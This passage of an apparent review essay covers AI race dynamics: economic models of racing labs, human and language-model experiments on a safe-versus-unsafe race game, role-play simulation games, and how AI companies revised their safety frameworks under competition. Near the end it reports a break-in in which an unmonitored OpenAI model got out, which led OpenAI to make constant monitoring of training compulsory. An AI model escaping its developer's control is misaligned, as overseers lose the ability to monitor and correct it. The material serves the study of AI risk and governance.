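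*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, models firms that can stop but can't start again. It finds that if each firm gets only very noisy information about its rival, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops can't rely on its rival to notice in time. If information is good enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer to stop second. They may still stop much later than a monopolist would, because each may keep going, believing the other is about to stop.

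The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster, but two rational firms with high trust are very unlikely to race forever.

Tan is less confident about transparency. He agrees that reliable monitoring can calm a race while both countries are far from AGI, since neither has to fear a surprise. But a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This doesn't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm that falls behind still earns profits. Monitoring is therefore more likely to calm a race between companies that can survive coming second than one between countries that expect to lose their independence if they do.

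### Three labs and a common rule

Gan studies the period after AI can automate the engineering of AI systems but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Each lab uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Delay has a benefit and a cost in this model. Each year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%, but a slower lab also spends more months with each dangerous system. On Gan's numbers, the benefit is much larger:

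| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusts the model's hazard to match the 75%. The model adds an estimate of how much difference a rule would make if those figures were right.

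A research share of 0.06% allows more research than the figure suggests, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, making it nearly 3,000 times greater after 69 months. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a rule designed to protect the public might be stricter.

The racing labs go so much faster for two reasons. One is the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The other is the contest for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

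Gan measures these forces by how much an extra month of delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. Risk is expressed as cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which compensates them for receiving their profits a month later. For a racing lab, the externality adds 0.005 to the required reduction and the contest adds 0.075. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

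The contest seems to cause nearly all of the danger, but its share depends on the order in which we remove the two forces, as it did with the race and the difficulty of alignment:

| | Contest | No contest |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard externality** | 75% | 12% |
| **No hazard externality** | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. Removing it after the externality lowers the risk by 27 points, or 39% of the total. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

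If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4%. The direction of the result is unchanged, but the contest now accounts for an average of 44% of the reduction, so it is no longer the larger cause.

There is also a problem with how Gan measures the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then sets the prize's sensitivity to speed at whatever level produces that share. This attributes to the contest any haste that the other forces don't explain. But the labs may instead think the danger is smaller. If they believed that racing carried a 10% risk, impatience and the externality alone would make them spend more than half of their computing power on capability research. So we can't tell from their speed alone whether they are trapped by competition or less worried than the AI Futures Project.

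Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four under the same assumptions.

### One careful lab

If one of Gan's three labs slows down to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas the common rule would have reduced it to 6%. The risk stays high because the two rivals are still building dangerous systems quickly, and either can cause the catastrophe. Their response helps little, since the risk would have been about 61% if they hadn't slowed down. With a smaller prize, they might have sped up instead.

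Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that a firm's credible restraint should slow its competitors. Gan's result points in the same direction but is less hopeful, because it suggests that the effect could be small.

However, Gan's labs choose their pace once and keep to it. A careful lab can't offer to go slowly for as long as the others do, which is the kind of offer that makes pacing possible for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. The models differ in what one developer's restraint can achieve:

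| Model | What rivals can do | Effect of one developer's restraint on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploy immediately | None |
| Gan | Choose a somewhat slower pace | Removes most of one lab's third of the hazard, and a little of the others' |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Respond at any time | None if a level rival keeps racing, but it can remove all of the danger if the rival also paces |

Tan's result is close to one case of Fudenberg and Koh's, in which neither firm is ahead and the rival races whatever happens. The practical disagreement is about whether real rivals behave this way. If rival developers can see what each other is doing, there is less reason to assume that they will race regardless.

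### Audits and open research

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed. The audits don't slow the race, because a lab still gains just as much by going faster.

If audits pushed every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Combining the same share for safety with a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4%.

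The model's estimate that audits would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, an enormous reduction, depends on its assumption that they would cause labs to spend five times as much on safety. The model also treats an audit as a way to raise safety spending, whereas an auditor who could block a dangerous system would be imposing a kind of speed limit.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's systems together, so the lab would take into account all the danger its work created.

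Real publication is slower and less complete than in the model, and a lab could keep its best ideas secret. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and counts only the danger of misaligned AI, so the result doesn't cover terrorists or criminals who might use the published research. The model is a good argument that secrecy intensifies the race, but a much weaker argument for publishing everything.

### Economic growth and the cost of delay

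If Gan's labs learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down, because extra time would only mean more exposure to danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) builds a general argument on this point. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race for a long lead.

They distinguish two kinds of danger. One, state risk, comes from having a technology. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. If the world takes 20 years to pass through a stage with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If faster progress shortens the stage to 10 years, the chance is under 10%. Stopping permanently at that stage would be worst, because the risk would never end.

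Transition risk comes from developing something new, for example by running an experiment that might go wrong. Doing the same experiments twice as fast halves the number of years they take. If this also doubles the annual hazard, the total hazard is unchanged. Suppose the annual hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power *z*. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total hazard by 2^(*z* − 1), which is one half if *z* is 0, one if *z* is 1, and two if *z* is 2. People who worry about an AI race believe that hurried work is disproportionately dangerous. If they are right, *z* is above 1 and going faster increases the total hazard.

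Growth can also make people willing to pay for safety. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income. As it gets richer, it gains less from a little more consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that risk can therefore rise and later fall with growth. In their model, this gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before.

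In their main simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. A newer version of the paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

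This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing AI, because it applies when dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. An AI race speeds up capabilities in particular, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper includes an example where this is disastrous. In that example, dangerous technology advances faster but safety measures arrive no sooner, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. Pausing capability research while safety research continues would instead slow dangerous technology relative to safety measures.

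Their argument about wealth also assumes that a single planner sets the best policy for society, which competition can prevent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the condition that nothing, "such as lack of coordination", stops humanity from buying the extra safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, made the same objection, arguing that people who fear conquest may pay for dangerous technology however rich they are.

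### Where the hazards come from

All of these models take the hazard as an input. Tan leaves the chance and cost of a catastrophe as free variables. Fudenberg and Koh assume a hazard and a rate of safety progress, then work out what firms would do. Gan uses the 75% from the AI Futures Project and a lower figure of 25%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let policy change the hazard, but they set its present level to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The one-shot models also take the hazard as an input, such as the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model.

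The models can therefore show how competition would change a given danger, but not whether that danger is large. A high probability of catastrophe in their results mostly comes from assuming a high hazard.

Spread over 18 months, Gan's 75% is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, roughly 900 times the 0.001 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present. The two figures describe different periods, since Gan's applies only once AI can automate its own engineering, but the difference is large enough to reverse the firms' behaviour. In the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cutoffs are 2% and 5% a year. Firms that face the lower hazard race, and both would choose to. At the higher hazard, constant racing isn't an equilibrium. Profits would probably grow much faster than 4% a year during Gan's 18 months, which would raise the cutoffs, so the comparison also depends on the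 growth rate of profits, which nobody has measured either.

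## Experiments with people and language models

The models so far assume that developers act rationally, and experiments can test whether people do. The main experiment on AI races is based on an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best choice.

### The evolutionary race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set out the game:

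1. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs something and moves the developer forward at normal speed. Unsafe play is free and faster.
2. Developers earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.
3. A developer that always plays unsafe has a fixed probability of a setback that wipes out its earnings. One that plays unsafe half of the time runs half that risk.
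4. Strategies that earn more spread, because other developers imitate them.

Suppose two developers race, unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short, so the prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. The developers split the prize whether both play safe or both play unsafe, but they get it sooner if both play unsafe. They are therefore better off both playing safe only if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

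Safe play spreads by imitation only if the risk is much higher than this. If half of all developers are unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. To cancel this 4.5-fold advantage, the risk must be above 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up playing unsafe even though they would all earn more by playing safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. With five developers in each race, it extends to 94%, because a single unsafe developer beats all the safe ones.

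When the risk of an accident is below 33%, unsafe play is better for all the developers, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do harm. They also find that developers can be too careful in very long races. But their measure of welfare counts only what the developers earn, so it leaves out the harm an accident would do to anyone else.

The model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe play when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

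### Strangers racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of this game online. Each participant ran a company racing against one other company. A safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, and unsafe moves also paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

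The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

This table gives the expected earnings of players who never change their move, and how often the real players chose unsafe from the second round on:

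| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe moves by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum of 10%, both players do slightly better if both race than if both play safe, so there is no trap. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always safe and always unsafe is a trust dilemma. At 60%, a player should play safe if it thinks its rival is more than 68% likely to do so, while at 90% the threshold is only 3%. Raising the maximum should therefore have made safety far more attractive.

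It made no significant difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that it would, meaning they recorded the prediction publicly before collecting the data. Their main analysis covers 338 people, who made 2,888 decisions. The groups are large enough that a big effect is unlikely, but a drop of a few percentage points is still possible. The results also didn't support the other preregistered hypothesis, that people's attitudes to risk would predict unsafe play. The researchers had measured those attitudes before the race by asking each participant to choose between gambles.

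Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which may explain some of the risk-taking. One unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, even at the highest maximum risk. If both players think this way, each wants to make one more unsafe move than the other. But at the highest maximum risk, a winner who played unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

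The group with a 10% maximum played unsafe more often than the other groups. But Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing how the others behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they found no significant difference in behaviour between this group and the others.

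### Copying a rival and falling behind

With both hypotheses rejected, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. This kind of exploratory analysis is weaker evidence, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance. They report that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so, and when they were behind. How well these findings hold up depends on the statistical model:

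| Statistical model | Effect of the rival's unsafe move | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, with the player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Full | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Full, with the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

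The numbers are changes in the logarithm of the odds of an unsafe move. An effect of 0.607 multiplies the odds by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

The effect of the rival's move is positive in every model, but it falls by more than half in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. So some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

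The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title, and at most it applies to people who had just played safe. In the simple models, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafe, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead. The full models let the effect of position depend on the previous round. Their negative estimates, which link being behind to more unsafe play, apply only when both players had just played safe. If the player had just played unsafe, the last full model gives an effect of about +0.2, which links being ahead to more unsafe play.

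Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so the results can't show how much risk competition added. Someone playing alone might also have chosen unsafe moves for the higher earnings in each round. The experiment does show how people respond to an anonymous rival in a task lasting about 20 minutes, when they can't talk to each other or make an agreement. By contrast, a company's board can take months over a decision, consult lawyers and negotiate with its competitors, and a government can change the rules for everyone.

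### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

In the experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas the catastrophe that people fear from AI, such as the winner's AI killing everyone, would hit the losers too. This difference matters because coming second in the experiment was safe and could earn more than winning. Suppose one player always plays unsafe, and the other starts safe and then copies. The copier stays half a step behind and earns about 17 units with no risk, while the winner can expect only about 12 at the highest maximum risk.

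Sharing the risk could therefore give people less reason to hold back, in line with Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing. Han and colleagues tested this in their model by making an unsafe developer's setback also hit its rival. This changed little in short races, since a careful developer that loses the race has little that a setback could take away. In long races it made unsafe play more common, because being careful no longer protected a developer from setbacks caused by a reckless rival.

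People might react to a shared danger differently from the developers in a model. Someone willing to gamble with their own £2 may not want to gamble with a stranger's. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test this, so their experiment doesn't show whether a shared danger would make people more or less careful.

Their setback is closer to the liability that Tan proposes, which only the leader would pay. A higher maximum had no visible effect, which is discouraging for that remedy. But a company facing bankruptcy has much more at stake than these participants, and can afford to hire someone to work out the odds.

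### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It ranged from 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite.

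The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table compares five of them with people and with an evolutionary model of the experiment:

| | Unsafe play at 10% | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
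| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, behaved more like a calculating player. It played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk.

People varied much more than any one language model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was almost the same as people's, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, was a poor predictor of what the model did. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for human ones, even when their averages match.

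Telling a language model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the experiments with people, the players' own attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A company that let AI agents decide how fast to develop could make them cautious or reckless by changing one sentence in their instructions.

Some of this behaviour may come from confusion. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The test didn't include any of the seven models above, so we don't know how well they understood the game.

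Only the two GPT models played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Several of the theoretical models predict that more competitors mean more danger. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, but this is a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe around 85% of the time in every position.

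### Simulation games with experts

Role-playing games let players negotiate, spy on each other and break promises, which the online experiment didn't allow. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. They choose research projects and policies over several simulated years, and may keep them secret. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

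Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. They came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five larger sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

This knowledge didn't stop them from racing. When research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. The companies talked to governments about safety while often neglecting it themselves. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side about to lose launched an attack to stop the winner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many games ended in disaster.

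Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke it in secret. Hurried deals near the end of a game seldom satisfied both governments. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and then signed a treaty with strict verification. Governments usually had to nationalise the companies or form partnerships with them to bring them into line. Promises by each state to respect the other's independence also helped, because the loser then had less reason to attack.

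Players sometimes paused well before reaching the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe. They did not hold back at the last moment, when waiting could mean losing. This fits Tan's argument that a race is easier to calm while both sides are still far from the finish.

These findings rest on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also encourage racing, because they give each team conditions for victory and make companies race ahead unless governments act. Players can gamble with humanity's survival in the final turn without facing the consequences, whereas a real minister or chief executive would have to live with the result or could die from it. The games are therefore more useful for finding moves that planners may have overlooked, such as an attack by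 the runner-up, than for estimating how often a real government would make them.

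## Observation: how AI companies behave under competition

AI companies are risking their money, reputations and possibly everyone's lives, so their conduct is more direct evidence about the real race than any experiment or game. Their conduct is also harder to interpret, because competition is only one influence on it.

### Money and speed

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion on data centres and other capital projects since 2023 and are on course to spend another $745 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July 2026, Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion in future spending commitments at the same four companies. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounted for about $900 billion of this, roughly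 nine times as much as a year earlier.

The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that the count, which now included Oracle, had passed $3 trillion by late October. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and a few things unrelated to AI. Morgan Stanley reached a similar figure in August for seven companies, counting only commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) adds that debts and leases already on the balance sheets come to another $770 billion.

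Some investors worry that AI companies are spending too much, rather than moving too slowly. In July Alphabet reported that more cash had left the company than had come in over the last quarter, for the first time. Its shares fell nearly 7% despite a profit of $112 billion (Fortune, 2026). By October Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative too. In February the analyst Gil Luria had already summed up shareholders' mood with the complaint that "you're investing all our money" (Fortune, 2026).

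OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position because of their planned share sales. Mills reports that they need to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. They also have to stop customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. An investor who dislikes spending on data centres may still want a finished model on sale as soon as possible.

A company that pauses training new models still has to pay for the data centres it has leased, but it can use them to serve customers or do safety research, so a pause is less expensive than it looks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the top companies should not use their computing power to improve models. Their spending commits companies to selling a lot of AI, but they have to make it more capable only if customers would otherwise leave for a rival.

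Some of the rivals also own stakes in each other. Fortune attributes 69% of Alphabet's record profit to paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, so Alphabet gets richer when Anthropic does well. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity and make the race safer.

Google hasn't visibly slowed down. On 18 November 2026 it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, it roughly matched Fable at about half the cost per task.

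Such a pace leaves little time to test each model from scratch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to repeat the full assessment for a new version of a model only if the version has meaningfully better abilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. This is reasonable if the versions are similar, but it relies on Google's judgement of what counts as similar.

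### Promises that depend on rivals

An AI company's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Companies revise these documents every year or so and usually explain why, so we can see what they were willing to promise as competition intensified.

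Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the removal to a collective-action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses leaves careless ones to set the pace. One executive told TIME that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

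This is what the pessimists predict, and it happened at the company whose chief executive hopes for a race to the top. However, no rival had forced Anthropic to do it. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also says that it had met its existing safety standard alone and at a reasonable cost, so it was dropping a promise that it expected to become too expensive later.

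The company gave other reasons that might apply even to a monopolist. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies might be impossible for any company without government help.

People disagree about how binding the promise ever was. An Anthropic employee, in a personal post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If a company can cancel a promise when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage, its rivals have little reason to rely on the promise, even in a trust dilemma.

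Anthropic now makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive. Even if each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of showing that its safety measures were strong, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

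This gap could matter soon. Anthropic uses the automation of AI research to define a highly capable model. In November 2026, it told investors in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met that threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones.

OpenAI had added its own exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than this suggests.

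Google DeepMind considers its rivals when it decides whether a model that could help criminals is safe to release. It reasons that releasing the model adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. Suppose three developers have models that could help a terrorist. Once one releases its model without safeguards, the other two add almost no danger by doing the same. This reasoning is correct, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for all three.

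The argument applies poorly to loss of control, because each additional misaligned system adds danger. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors it considers before deploying a system that could automate AI research. However, it still allows its protection of such a system against theft to be only as good as that of comparable models.

### Which safeguards became weaker

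The companies also made changes that had nothing to do with rivals, at least officially:

| Date | Change | Effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Less frequent tests | More thorough tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | Narrower | A focus on risks that meet new criteria |
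| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to respond to a rival's unsafe release | Weaker, with conditions | Rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its next security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker | The main threats didn't depend on them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause but adds regular risk reports and some outside review | Weaker promise, more openness | Rivals, unclear tests and slow governments |
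| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds earlier warning levels and better security | Stronger | Some risks appear sooner |
| August 2026 | OpenAI makes constant monitoring compulsory when training its best models | Stronger | A break-in by one of its models, and the abilities of another |

Competition from rivals is an official reason for only two of the seven changes, though these two are arguably the most serious retreats. The other official reasons might be sincere, or they might hide a wish to move faster, but testing half as often saves time either way.

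There is also some evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates its first version to 17 May 2024. But governments were pressing companies for such policies at international summits in November 2023 and May 2024, so they probably deserve some of the credit. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions, and all three frameworks now have one that concerns rivals.

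Law may influence AI companies more dependably than voluntary commitments do. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers the manipulation of elections and public opinion.

### Shorter tests and a delayed model

Public evidence of shortened testing is thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI was automating many of its tests at the time, so shorter reviews weren't necessarily worse.

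In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

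The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power that such training needs. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that sets the company back by about seven weeks. OpenAI accepted this delay, though a modest one, while its rivals were still advancing, which shouldn't happen if competition rules out caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the critical rating and described the stronger safeguards that would accompany the model's release.

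A rule that OpenAI had written in advance probably helped, since ignoring it would have been embarrassing. The company then announced that it was rewriting the framework containing the rule. So far, stricter rules for training seem likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

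The break-in that helped prompt all this is weaker evidence about competition than it seems. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that got out, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A hurried company is more likely to make that mistake, but a company with no rivals could make it too.

It is also hard to tell how OpenAI's planned share sale has affected safety. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and that it described this as streamlining before the sale. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for different risks. This could mean that safety work lost its independence, or that it gained influence inside the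 teams that build the models.

Anthropic decided differently from OpenAI that August. A week after the Astra announcement, it said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic may have been under more pressure to continue, or its models may have been safer.

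AI companies announce their delays, which makes them look responsible, but the public usually learns about shortened tests only through leaks. The public record therefore probably makes these companies seem more careful than they are.

### Lobbying and elections

A company's lobbying, unlike its speed, can help show whether it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because a trapped company should want a law that slows everyone down.

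In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and Newsom signed it.

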